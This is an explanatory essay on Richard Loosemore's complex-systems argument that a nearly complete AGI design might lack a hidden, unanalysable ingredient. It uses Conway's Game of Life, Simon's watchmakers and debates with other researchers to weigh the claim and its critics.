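# The complex-systems argument that general intelligence may depend on a hidden design ingredient

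## Complex systems and the gap between the parts and the whole

The complex-systems argument about artificial intelligence starts from the claim that a mind may be a system whose overall behaviour nobody can work out from the rules its parts follow. If so, people who design an artificial mind part by part might build nearly all of it correctly and still get almost no intelligence.

Two AI researchers did much to press the question. Richard Loosemore raised it in a 2005 post, *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, on SL4, a mailing list about machines smarter than humans. Ben Goertzel had built a theory of the mind on complex-systems ideas by the time of his 1997 book *From Complexity to Creativity*. In 2011, he and Jared Wigmore reached a related claim through what Goertzel calls cognitive synergy, in which different mental processes help one another.

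### General intelligence, and plans for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can learn and perform about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. Writers disagree about the exact standard. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the main definitions by what they measure, such as task performance, replacement of paid labour or efficiency in learning new skills, and shows that the same system can count as AGI under one definition but not under another. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard altogether, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

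How abilities combine matters more to the question of the nearly complete mind than how high the standard for general intelligence is set. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set that standard at a well-educated adult and split intelligence into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. They point out that a system could score 90 per cent overall and zero on storing long-term memories, so the total would hide a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest component limits its power.

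*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this worry by replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages governed by a number p. At p = 1 the result is the ordinary average, and lower values of p penalise imbalance between the abilities more heavily. Nine perfect scores and one zero have an ordinary average of 90 per cent, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero. Both numbers are scoring conventions, and neither measures what a mind with one part missing could do. Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, concluded that tests for a finished human-level system are fairly easy to state, such as whether a robot can graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress remain problematic.

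A cognitive architecture is a plan of the parts of a mind and how they interact. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, in *Symbolic Architectures for Cognition*, define it as the fixed structure that provides the frame for mental processing. If a mind were a house, its architecture would be the foundations, rooms and roof, while its beliefs and knowledge would be more like the furniture, which comes and goes. *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023) quotes a definition that calls an architecture a *hypothesis* about the fixed structures and processes that together yield a mind. Researchers have had little trouble proposing such hypotheses. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the number of existing architectures at close to several hundred, which suggests that requiring a design to be plausible on paper rules out few of them.

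### Complicated and complex

An airliner is complicated rather than complex. It has a vast number of parts, but engineers can run an engine on a test stand, bend a wing in a rig, and calculate from the results how the aeroplane will fly. *Engineering complex systems* (Ottino, 2004) makes the same point with the most elaborate mechanical watches. A watchmaker can understand each piece in isolation and reassemble the whole.

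Ottino adds that one key defect may bring a complicated system to a halt. So a nearly complete machine that does nothing is not unique to complex systems. A watch stops if one wheel is removed. But the watchmaker can see the gap and infer from the neighbouring wheels what should fill it. A missing part is harder to identify when the parts that are present give no such clue.

Amaral and Lee (2006), in *Engineering Complex Systems*, contrast sending people to Mars with sustaining a colony there. The journey poses very hard problems, such as radiation and landing a heavy load, but engineers can solve them one at a time and combine the solutions. A colony that grows its own food and makes its own oxygen needs an ecosystem, which exists only as a whole. Amaral and Lee cite Biosphere 2, a sealed glass dome built for $150 million, as a warning. Eight people tried to live there from 1991 to 1993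 on what they grew and recycled. The experiment failed, with low crop yields and a one-quarter drop in the oxygen supply.

Amaral and Lee call a system complex if it has many interacting elements and displays organisation that is not imposed from outside. That definition covers ant colonies, traffic and the internet, which is too broad for an argument about designing minds. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, uses a narrower one, in which a complex system has many interacting parts and overall regularities that, so far as anyone knows, cannot be derived from the rules of the parts. He notes that most systems of simple, adaptive, interacting units either behave chaotically or, less often, lock into one state, and that only the rest, which behave in an orderly way, are complex.

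A *local rule* determines what one part does, given the state of the parts around it. *Global behaviour* is what the whole system does over time. *Emergence* is the appearance of regularities in the global behaviour that no local rule contains. Loosemore calls the missing analytic link between local rules and global behaviour the *global-local disconnect*.

### The Game of Life

The standard illustration, and Loosemore's own, is a solitaire game by the Cambridge mathematician John Conway. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced it to the public. The board is an endless grid of squares. Each cell is either live or empty, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At every tick, all cells change at once by these rules:

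- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A live cell with fewer than two, or more than three, dies.
- An empty cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.

Take a horizontal row of three live cells on an otherwise empty board. To find the next state, count the live neighbours of every cell in and around the row:

| | Far left | Left | Middle | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
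| Row above | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| The row itself | 1 | 1 (live) | 2 (live) | 1 (live) | 1 |
| Row below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each end cell has one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two, so it survives. The empty cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come alive and form a column with it. The four empty cells with two live neighbours stay empty, because a birth requires exactly three.

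On the second tick, the top and bottom cells of the column die because each has only one live neighbour, the middle cell. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives. The empty cells to its left and right each touch all three live cells, so they come alive. This restores the original row, and the pattern, which Conway called a blinker, will flip between row and column forever.

Anyone who has done this sum can predict the blinker without playing the game out. After a million ticks it will be a row, because a million is even. Other patterns have no such shortcut. The R pentomino has only five cells, yet Conway followed it for 460 ticks without learning its fate. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan at Case Western Reserve University first established that it settles down after 1,103 ticks. By then it has thrown off six small travelling patterns. Tiny changes to a pattern can also matter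 a great deal. A letter H made of seven cells vanishes on the sixth tick, but if its centre cell is moved up by one to make an arch, the pattern runs for 173 ticks and leaves thirteen small objects behind.

A system is *computationally irreducible*, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, if the only way to learn its result is to run it. The blinker is reducible, but nobody has a formula for the R pentomino. The conclusion is firmer for the game as a whole. Life can carry out any computation, given enough room and time, so no procedure can decide, for every starting pattern and every target pattern, whether the first will ever lead to the second. This limits general methods, but people can still analyse many individual patterns.

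The travelling patterns are gliders. A glider has five cells, and after four ticks the same shape reappears one square further along a diagonal. Cells only come alive and die, and nothing in the rules concerns movement. Conway's group came upon the glider while following the R pentomino. Finding it was the difficulty; once someone has drawn it, a child can check it in four steps.

The glider gun has a similar history. Conway had written the rules but did not know whether they allowed a finite pattern to grow without limit. He conjectured that they did not, and offered $50 for a proof or disproof before the end of 1970. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the money in November. Bill Gosper, using a program that displayed the life histories of patterns on a screen, found a configuration that emits a new glider every 30 ticks. Each glider adds five live cells, so the population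 grows forever.

In 1994 Nathan Thompson devised HighLife, which differs from Life only in that an empty cell also comes alive if it has exactly six live neighbours. No cell near a blinker ever has six, as the table shows, so blinkers behave as before, and so do many other small patterns. Large patterns engineered for one game typically fail in the other. HighLife also contains a pattern that copies itself, which would be hard to guess from the added rule. Someone who made this one mistake when copying Conway's rules, and tested the copy on blinkers, would conclude that it was perfect.

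### Predicting, deriving and engineering

People who argue about complex systems and AI tend to conflate three claims: that the whole is hard to predict, that nobody can derive it by analysis, and that nobody can engineer it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and their consequences are very different.

The mildest form of the gap between the parts and the whole is difficulty of prediction. People can't foresee how the R pentomino in Conway's Game of Life will develop, but a computer can run it to the end in an instant and get the same answer every time. AI designers routinely work with this kind of unpredictability. A program that searches for a good plan is useful because its designers don't know the plan in advance.

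Loosemore asks for a set of equations that would derive all of Life's regular forms, including glider guns, from its rules, and he believes that no such set exists. One of his correspondents objected that running many simulations and looking for patterns is also a way of explaining those forms. The dispute is partly about what "explain" means. Simulation shows that the rules produce gliders, but it doesn't provide a compact relation between rules and gliders like the one Newton had between the law of gravity and the shape of an orbit.

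Loosemore (2007) explains that the difference matters to engineers because they start from a wanted behaviour and have to choose the parts. If a compact relation had connected Conway's rules to the patterns they produced, he would have had some hope of working back from the patterns he wanted to the rules, because people can often follow such a relation in both directions. This is why Newton could guess the inverse-square law from elliptical orbits. If orbits had instead had some bizarre shape that came out of exchanges among five million species of particle, and that only simulation could reveal, Newton would have had nothing to guess from.

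Only the claim about engineering threatens the design of AI. Builders can tolerate surprises and do without a theory as long as they have some way to find parts that work. They may have one even if nobody can derive the behavior of the whole system from its parts. Programmers, for example, seldom prove a large program correct as a whole before releasing it; they test it and fix the errors they find.

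Life provides evidence on both sides. Conway did choose his rules with aims in mind. He wanted some patterns that apparently grow without limit, no simple proof that any of them does, and small patterns that change for a long time before they settle. Gardner reports that he met these aims after a long period of experiment. But the aims concerned only the general character of the game, and finding rules that produce a list of particular patterns would have been far harder. Once the rules were fixed and players had found gliders and guns, ordinary engineering became possible. The MIT group placed eight guns so that their streams of gliders assemble and launch a larger travelling pattern about every 300 ticks, and later enthusiasts built working computers on the board. However, they were choosing patterns under known rules, which is much easier than choosing the rules.

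Engineers who study complex systems mostly make the claim in a limited form. Lloyd, in *Complex systems*, says that engineers have worked on such systems since engineering began, which is true in the broad sense of "complex". Ottino answers that engineers developed the components of the highways and the internet but did not plan how they would connect. Bar-Yam (2005), in *About engineering complex systems*, attributes the failure to one method, dividing a system into pieces that separate teams plan in advance. He argues that this method fails when the pieces depend too heavily on one another, and he proposes an evolutionary kind of engineering instead.

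So the surviving claim is that nobody can be expected to engineer a complex system by reasoning back from the desired whole to the necessary parts. Engineering one may still be possible, but the designer has to find the parts by trial. This was easy for Conway, who could test a rule with counters on a board and see at once whether the patterns died or grew too fast. It would be as easy for someone building a mind only if a nearly right design produced nearly right behavior.

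## Loosemore's argument, premise by premise

Loosemore doubts that a nearly right design for a mind would behave nearly right, and he thinks that the usual ways of doing AI would never alert a designer to the difference. He developed the argument on SL4 in 2005 and 2006, and in a paper for a 2006 workshop on AGI whose proceedings came out the next year. The clearest version is a comment he left in March 2008 under a blogger's review of that paper. It has four steps:

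1. Systems whose parts interact in tangled, nonlinear ways usually show regularities in the whole that nobody can derive from the parts.
2. Every serious design for an AGI contains such interactions once it includes the machinery by which the system learns and develops.
3. So intelligence is probably complex, at least to some degree.
4. If it is, designers have no reason to expect success from working back from the behaviour they want to the mechanisms, or from extending a system that works on a narrow task.

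Loosemore calls this the *complex systems problem*. He says that other approaches will achieve AGI, and he allows that an AGI built by the methods he attacks might not be complex, though every indication he knows of suggests it would be.

Loosemore's argument is about risk. A whole field relies on one design method, and he thinks experience with other complex systems gives strong grounds to expect that method to fail. Critics therefore need to show that the risk is small, rather than just point out that he has no proof.

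### Tangled parts

When Loosemore calls a mind complex, he is making a claim about its mechanisms. He says that in all the systems people have described as complex, the low-level units depend on one another in ways that no mathematician could describe with equations that anyone could hope to solve. He admits that he cannot define this kind of dependence exactly, and that no fixed set of features always produces complexity.

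In April 2008 he nevertheless listed four features on his blog and wrote that they are enough. Nobody, he claimed, understands any natural or engineered system whose parts have all of them:

- **Memory.** A part uses stored information about its past when it decides what to do now.
- **Development.** A part adapts, changing its character over time.
- **Identity.** The result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part, and not only on their types.
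- **Nonlinearity.** The functions that describe the behaviour are deeply nonlinear, so effects are not proportional to causes.

A nitrogen molecule has no memory, does not develop and is interchangeable with any other nitrogen molecule. That is one reason physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each molecule. Traders in a stock market have all four of the features Loosemore lists: memory, development, individuality and nonlinearity. The cells in Conway's Game of Life, his standard example of a complex system, have only nonlinearity. Each cell's next state depends only on the current state of the grid, the rule never changes, and the cells are interchangeable. A system can therefore be complex without most of the features, so Loosemore must mean that the four are sufficient for complexity, not necessary.

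A reader of the blog review objected that none of this is new. Computer scientists have known since Alan Turing that no general method can predict what a program will do, yet programmers write software that works. The reader asked why AI programs should be different.

Loosemore replied that he was not arguing from incomputability. Turing's result covers every program, so it cannot explain why people can design a payroll system to order but not the Game of Life. Programmers can design working software because they mostly keep its parts from tangling. They write routines that each do one job and affect the rest of the program only through a narrow interface. The objection misses Loosemore's argument, but it shows that he needs evidence that designers fail with tangled systems in particular.

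Loosemore's argument depends on the claim that systems with tangled parts are nearly always complex. A census of complex systems cannot establish this, because it could show only that complex systems nearly always have tangled parts. Someone would also have to count the tangled systems that do what their designers intended. Loosemore asserts the claim without giving counts in his 2006 post, where an imagined complexity theorist reports that whenever people add adaptive mechanisms of this kind, the system turns out chaotic, dead or complex.

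Edward Porter, who defended Goertzel's designs on a mailing list about AGI, looked for the missing cases. At first he could not name one. He then proposed Soar and LIDA, two cognitive architectures that, as he understood it, worked roughly as their designers planned, with a fair amount of experiment during development. His favourite example was Google's search system, which stores past inputs, adapts its indexes, distinguishes individual users and makes nonlinear decisions. It had been stable for about a decade.

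Loosemore answered that he had never denied that narrow systems can work. He claimed that nobody can extend them into an AGI. He accused their builders of "mollycoddling" them by running them for short periods, in restricted settings, with symbols whose meaning the programmers had supplied. In his view, the effects of complexity would take over only when a system had to manage by itself for a lifetime.

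Porter replied that the blog post contained no such restriction, and that Loosemore now offered no way to estimate how large a system must be, or how much of each feature it must have, before design fails. Porter has the stronger argument here. If Google's search system has all four features, then the four features are not enough, and Loosemore's argument must depend largely on scale or independence, neither of which he said how to measure. Porter did concede that a search engine is less exposed to the danger than some AGIs would be, and that getting all the parts of an AGI to work together automatically is the one really big problem left besides hardware and programming tools.

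### What learning adds

Loosemore accepts that the core of a design may be perfectly orderly. He expects complexity to enter through the machinery the core needs in order to be a mind, which must acquire knowledge and connect symbols inside the system to things outside it (*grounding*). Designers can postpone the problem by supplying the symbols themselves. A system with a few well-structured pieces of knowledge may then work well for some time before it gradually fails.

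*The Relevance of Complex Systems* compares this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles. Any small group of tiles fits well, so someone who inspects a small patch will conclude that the method works. Gaps appear only when the tiler tries to cover the whole surface.

Some designers, including Goertzel, accept that an AGI will contain such mechanisms. A designer who accepts this can still hope to control the complexity. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes a design from Goertzel's project in which, until the system reaches human level, its knowledge and rules of thumb evolve in complex ways while its core algorithms stay fixed. The fixed core gives the designer something to analyse, but it does not by itself prevent a gap between the parts and the whole. Conway's Game of Life has such a gap even though its rules are fixed.

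Michael Wilson (2005), in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, argued on SL4 for keeping the tangle out by using AGI designs open to formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such an AGI would resemble ordinary software more than an organism, and Wilson thought it would also make better use of computers, which are designed to run ordinary software. He said that researchers knew the grounding problem well and had made several credible attempts at it, though most had not yet been tested by experiment. One was a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose main concern was how to make an AGI safe. Wilson granted that this design offered only an abstract solution, without much constructive detail.

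Loosemore challenged his critics to show him a working system that forms increasingly abstract concepts, in fields far from its original programming, without any code that is liable to become complex. Wilson had no such system to show. He replied that no research programme could meet this standard, because nobody had built a complete AGI of any kind.

Systems that learn pose a further problem for verification. An engineer may be able to prove that a learning procedure reduces the error on the examples it receives, but this does not establish how the system will behave after it has learned something its designers did not foresee. Loosemore's claim about learning is therefore a fair description of the designs that he and his critics could point to. But he generalises from those designs, and one verified system that learned broadly would overturn the claim.

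### How complex a mind would have to be

Loosemore thinks nobody can prove that intelligence is complex, even in principle, because a proof would have to derive behaviour from mechanisms, and the global-local disconnect prevents that. He relies instead on the mechanisms that keep appearing in designs and on the lack of an analytic account of the mind.

The blogger who reviewed his paper reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. A planning program with unlimited time could examine every possible plan, so its design would follow directly from the definition of a good plan. A real planner has to skip most of the possibilities, and the definition doesn't specify which ones. A general intelligence would have to approximate in this way at every step, so the blogger was willing to grant that experiment might have to come before logic in designing one.

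Loosemore declined the blogger's support. He said that if the trouble lay in hard tasks such as planning, critics could reply that planners get better every year and that he was merely pessimistic about the rate of progress. But the blogger's argument, unlike Loosemore's, does not rely on comparing minds to ecosystems or markets to explain why we should expect a gap between what a designer wants and the mechanisms that achieve it.

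"Complex to some degree" is a weak conclusion, and a small degree might do no harm. In 1962 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave a well-known reason for expecting the degree to be small. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have a thousand parts. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if a phone call interrupts him, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch.

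If there is a one per cent chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, Tempus gets through a thousand parts without a call about 43 times in a million (0.99^1000). Hora gets through ten about nine times in ten (0.99^10). Evolution also builds under constant interruption, so Simon expected it to produce systems made of stable units. He called such systems *nearly decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within units and weak between them.

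If minds are like this, a designer can build and test memory, vision and language more or less separately, and anything that can't be derived stays inside the units. This is probably the best general reason to think Loosemore exaggerates the risk.

Near-decomposability has two limits as a reply to Loosemore. First, the units in a nearly decomposable system behave independently only over short periods. Over long periods, each responds to the overall state of the others, and the failures Loosemore predicts occur over a long period of learning. Second, Wilson wrote in criticizing a different proposal that even if intelligence divides into modules, this only moves the hard work into specifying and building an adequate set of them. Near-decomposability makes it easier to find the faulty module, provided that the designer already has the right modules.

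### Working back from behaviour to mechanism

According to *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, systems with enormously different local rules often show the same global patterns. If that is right, a designer who reasons back to the rules from the wanted behaviour alone also has too many candidates to choose from.

The same observation also supports the opposing view, because if many different sets of rules lead to the same global pattern, a builder may not need the exact rules the human mind uses. Loosemore's argument holds only if intelligence is a rare pattern rather than one of these common ones, but he does not say which it is.

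Loosemore's main target was the Bayesian approach, which Yudkowsky defended. A Bayesian reasoner holds each belief with some probability and revises that probability by a fixed formula when evidence arrives. This method and a rule for choosing the action with the best expected result together give a mathematical account of ideal reasoning. Loosemore charged that supporters of the approach saw that intelligent behaviour is roughly Bayesian and concluded that the mechanism must be Bayesian as well. He compared them to the followers of the ancient astronomer Ptolemy, who described the planets as moving on circles upon circles, or epicycles. With enough epicycles they could match almost any path, but none of the circles corresponded to anything that moves a planet.

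Yudkowsky offered to bet Loosemore that he could describe how Bayesian reasoning, given infinite computing power, could handle any three subtleties of real intelligence Loosemore named. His model for this was AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and that no real computer could run. Loosemore replied that a Ptolemaic astronomer would have made the same offer, given infinitely many epicycles.

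Loosemore was right on this point, since a method that can describe everything with infinite resources gives a builder little guidance on what to do with finite ones. Yudkowsky also offered a better defence, saying that he used the Bayesian theory to *measure* the power of an intelligence, much as an aircraft designer measures lift. Knowing how to measure lift helps a great deal in building an aeroplane, though it is not enough. A theory used this way is not a claim about the mechanism, so the comparison with epicycles does not apply, but the designer still has to find a mechanism.

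Bayesian designers hoped to build a system that reasons in a Bayesian way both as a whole and in its parts. Loosemore objected in 2006 that complexity researchers had never come across a complex system with the same behaviour at both levels. He said such a system would be a "freak" and that anyone who expected to build one was acting on faith.

Some simple systems do this. The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed in the 1980s that in a network of variables without loops, each node can apply the rules of probability to messages from its neighbours, and the network will arrive at exactly the probabilities that one large Bayesian calculation would give. When the network has loops, the guarantee no longer holds and the messages may never settle. Loosemore had tried to exclude such examples in advance. He said he did not want more demonstrations that the core ideas were well behaved, because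 he expected the trouble to arise in the extended system that learns and grounds its own concepts. Pearl's result suggests that this was a sensible place to look, since feedback removes the guarantee.

Loosemore makes the same complaint about the habit of starting with a program that works in narrow circumstances and then generalising it. An early decision may confine the project to a region of *design space*, the set of all possible designs, from which no series of adjustments leads to human-level intelligence. He thinks every workable design may include a few mechanisms whose purpose nobody could have guessed.

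Wilson answered that when a system designed from a specification disappoints researchers, they fall back on trial and error. His example was Eurisko, a self-modifying program for which Douglas Lenat tried hundreds of handmade heuristics and many structural changes. This corrects Loosemore's account of how researchers work. But Eurisko did not become an AGI, and if Loosemore is right about corners of design space, hundreds of variations on one design may all lie in the same corner.

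### Whether anything could refute the argument

Loosemore predicted in 2008 that if he was right and the field ignored him, nobody would ever find clear evidence that he was right. Researchers would attribute each failure to not having done enough work yet. They would start and abandon new approaches, and make progress in separate areas but never join them. He added that this was exactly what fifty years of AI had looked like.

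The history of slow progress is weak evidence for Loosemore's argument, because many other explanations also predict it. The problem may simply be hard, or computers may have been too slow. *Emotional control* (2011) suggests that the same half-century of AI research may reflect a "complexity conundrum", in which any mind may always be too simple to understand the architecture that supports it, though the paper calls this idea handwaving. In 2005, Yudkowsky asked for something more useful from chaos theory, one piece of technical understanding that would let him make better-than-random guesses about specific outcomes. Loosemore correctly replied that chaos theory was not his subject, but he did not offer a specific prediction from complex systems research instead.

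The argument implies that nobody will build a general intelligence by specifying its mechanisms in advance and deriving from them that the whole will be intelligent, so a team that did this would refute it. Failed attempts are weak evidence for the argument, and that evidence becomes stronger only as the attempts become both more numerous and more varied.

Loosemore's forecast that the field would make little progress in general learning was easier to test, and it has done badly. Large language models learn to predict the next piece of a text, and this one training method has produced a range of skills that earlier researchers pursued separately. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues (2024) are sceptical about the route from such models to AGI, but in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* they describe the models as having abilities in reasoning and logic that nobody explicitly taught them.

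A defender of Loosemore can reply that large language models support his argument, because their developers did not deduce the mechanisms from the behaviour they wanted. They chose an architecture and a measure of error, and an automatic search over billions of numbers found the rest. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the argument to people who try to specify the mechanisms of a mind by hand, which the developers of these models do not do.

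### The claim that AGI is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith start from the same idea about minds and go much further. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons and put it in the same class as the perpetual motion machine. They also argue that engineers will never match even the general cognitive performance of a crow. They say the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that can predict the system's behaviour. They argue that nobody can construct such a model because the human neurocognitive system is complex, and no complex system can be modelled that way.

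Loosemore treats the lack of a derivation as a reason to build systems and observe them, while Landgrebe and Smith hold that there is nothing to build without an adequate model.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, attacks nearly every step of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. He distinguishes the epistemic claim that no mathematical method we now know can model a complex system from the logical claim that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical claim, but Rapaport finds that they support only the epistemic one. They offer no proof comparable to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Instead, they appeal to the opinion of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that nobody will ever make the necessary advance in mathematics. Rapaport also notes that they come close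 to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. Under that definition, it is trivially true that complex systems cannot be modelled, and the question becomes whether cognition is such a system.

His other main point is that an AGI does not need a perfect model of a brain. An emulation copies the process step by step, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. Human intelligence covers a range, and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within it. People don't have complete models of the world either. No animal senses everything around it, and one that did would be overwhelmed by irrelevant detail, so a partial model may be what makes action possible.

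Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate their case in terms of *ergodicity*. A process X is ergodic, roughly, if its average over a long enough time in one history equals its average over all possible histories:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

They use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this equation fails. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average multiplier is 1.05, which suggests growth of five per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once, in either order, goes from $100 to $90. Over a hundred rounds, a few enormous winners raise the average across all possible players from $100 to about $13,150, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses ends with about 52 cents.

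In machine learning, low error on training examples predicts low error on later cases only if those cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the later cases will always differ and no sample of past behaviour can be adequate.

This does not establish impossibility. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith respond that so simple a case does not generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model. A system can also lose a guarantee of good performance and still perform well. Landgrebe and Smith themselves hold that the human brain is wholly material and responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. On their view, then, one material system copes with an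 open world without first having a complete mathematical model of it, and they need to explain why a machine could not.

They respond to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because it could simulate any finite physical system. They say such a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can obtain. They call this obstacle "in-practice unobtainability" and do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if they were known. This is very close to Rapaport's epistemic "cannot", and it is too weak to support their conclusion that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They are more careful about benchmarks. They argue that contaminated and badly built tests exaggerate what AI systems can do, but they grant that this is no evidence against the possibility of AGI.

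### Too much complexity

Complexity might also limit AI if systems became unstable once they had too much of it. Susnjak, McIntosh and colleagues propose this in *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (*IEEE Transactions on Cybernetics*, 2026) and support it with simulations they designed in a 2024 preprint of the same title.

In their simulations, Susnjak and colleagues represent a hypothetical AI system only by its scores on 2, 5, 10 or 20 imaginary benchmarks, and use the average score as a stand-in for the system's complexity. Each score starts at a random value between 0 and 0.7. While the average is below 0.8, every score changes at each step by a random amount that tends to be positive and shrinks as the score rises. Once the average passes 0.8, the upward tendency disappears and each score moves up or down at random.

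The scores climb steadily and then become erratic because the second rule makes them erratic. According to the preprint, the threshold of 0.8 is arbitrary and "not empirically derived". Under the simulations' update rules, benchmarks influence one another only through the average that triggers the switch, so the model has almost none of the interaction between parts that makes a system complex in Loosemore's sense.

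The practical contribution is an alarm that goes off when the spread of the scores changes suddenly. On fresh simulations, it went off within ten steps of the switch 62.8 per cent of the time with two benchmarks and 95.5 per cent with twenty. The journal version compares the alarm with two established techniques, one that adds up small deviations until they become significant and one that measures how fast nearby paths separate. It also likens the simulated instability to the uneven abilities of large language models. The alarm could be useful if real AI systems had such a threshold, but the threshold is built into the simulations, so they cannot show that it exists in real systems.

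## The hidden ingredient and the tidied-up copy

Loosemore worried more about too little complexity than too much. He expected designers to strip out disorder that a mind needs, because it looks like noise. In mid-2008, a few months after his comment on the blog review, he explained the danger to the AGI mailing list by describing an imaginary nervous system. He stressed that he had made it up. He used it to illustrate how the complex systems problem could wreck a project, not as evidence that the problem is real.

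### The concept-builders

In Loosemore's story, evolution is improving a simple nervous system when it hits on a kind of unit he calls a *concept-builder*. Each concept-builder uses much of its energy in a permanent fight with the others. Most are asleep at any moment. Some produce new units, and some become obsessed with what a small cluster of other units is doing. Loosemore calls this "organized mayhem".

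Someone who looked inside the system would still see a good deal of order. One unit seems to stand for the concept *chair*, another for *upside-down*, another for *desperation*. New units seem to form when two old concepts combine. Loosemore remarks that people can already look inside to a limited extent through introspection. After enough of these observations, the observer comes to think of the system as a sensible mechanism with some noise in it.

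So the observer builds a tidied-up copy, in which every unit has a precise meaning and new concepts form by a procedure that anyone can follow. The observer believes the copy has lost only the waste that evolution left behind, but the original worked because its mechanisms competed. Loosemore compares the original to an ecology, where competing species keep one another in balance without cooperating. Removing some of the mechanisms that maintain the balance also removes most of the intelligence.

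Loosemore thought this could happen even in a mind that was 99 per cent understandable, with one per cent that appears to serve no purpose. He doesn't say what the percentages count, and he can't have meant them as measurements. But understanding 99 per cent of a system doesn't show how much that share contributes to what the system does. A team that has reproduced everything it understands may therefore think, without grounds, that it is nearly finished.

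Loosemore's March 2008 comment had described the missing part more soberly. A workable design might have basic units for objects and actions, links between them, and plausible rules for learning. It might also need a few mechanisms that maintain "funky parameters" with no meaning at the level of objects and actions. One could imagine, for instance, that the unit for chairs contains a number that rises while neighbouring units are idle and delays the unit's next response, but represents nothing about chairs. Loosemore suggested that such mechanisms may act as a kind of glue. There may be very few of them, but without them no adjustment of the other parts would bring the system up to human level.

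*Reducing AGI complexity*, a 2007 blog post, argues for this kind of tidying. It starts from one of Loosemore's own illustrations, a network of computers in which each machine runs a very simple program and exchanges messages with only about ten neighbours. The post accepts that complexity is a serious obstacle to AGI and that describing exactly how the brain works is almost impossible. It concludes that designers should cut complexity as far as they can and copy only the brain's high-level design. This is sensible engineering if the low-level mess is an accident of biology, but it would produce the tidied-up copy if the mess resembles the concept-builders' fight. A builder could not tell which is true from the high-level design alone.

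### Three options for a builder

Loosemore says that a builder whose copy disappoints cannot fix it by working out what the last one per cent does in the original and inventing an equivalent, or by adjusting the copy until it improves. The reason is that there is "no relationship at all" between what the missing mechanisms do for the system and what they look like. The builder would do no better than trying every possible mechanism one by one.

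The builder's position could be worse still. Perhaps nothing in the catalogue would rescue the tidy copy. Loosemore thinks it possible that every system able to match human intelligence contains a small amount of this weirdness, in a balance that makes the whole work, and that no clean version exists anywhere. He gives the builder three options:

1. Build the clean version and hope that it needs nothing else. If minds are like the concept-builder system, this will never work. Loosemore says that many AI researchers have chosen it.
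2. Build the clean version and then search for whatever weirdness it lacks. This could conceivably work, but the search might take a computer the size of a planet and as long as evolution took. Loosemore puts Goertzel in this group, which he considers more enlightened than the first.
3. Build something as close as possible to the human cognitive system, and close the remaining gap by adjusting parameters. Loosemore prefers this option because evolution has already done most of the searching.

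He adds that the second option would take forever even at a billionth of evolution's effort, but this is more rhetoric than calculation. Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, and a billionth of that is about seven months, so the difficulty would have to come entirely from needing a planet-sized computer. Nobody knows how much of evolution's effort went into finding mechanisms for intelligence, as opposed to keeping animals fed and free of parasites.

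Another member of the list doubted the third option because a monkey's brain is already close to a human one. This suggests that small differences between brains can matter a great deal, which is Loosemore's main point, but it also makes difficulty for him, since a builder would then have to get very close to the human design. The same member thought that evolution had probably missed other workable designs, and that people with modern tools and shared knowledge could reduce the trial and error.

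### Missing and unfindable

Even if Loosemore is right that nobody could infer the form of the missing mechanism from its purpose, people might still find it in other ways.

In the concept-builder story, the observer sees the ingredient, the fighting, but discards it without testing whether it matters. A more careful observer could put the discarded features back one at a time, or disable them one at a time in the original, and watch what happens. Neither procedure requires understanding why the fighting helps. This comparison is much harder with a real mind, because introspection shows little of the machinery and researchers can't switch human mental mechanisms off at will. In that case the ingredient is hard to find because the original is hard to inspect, and better instruments could change that.

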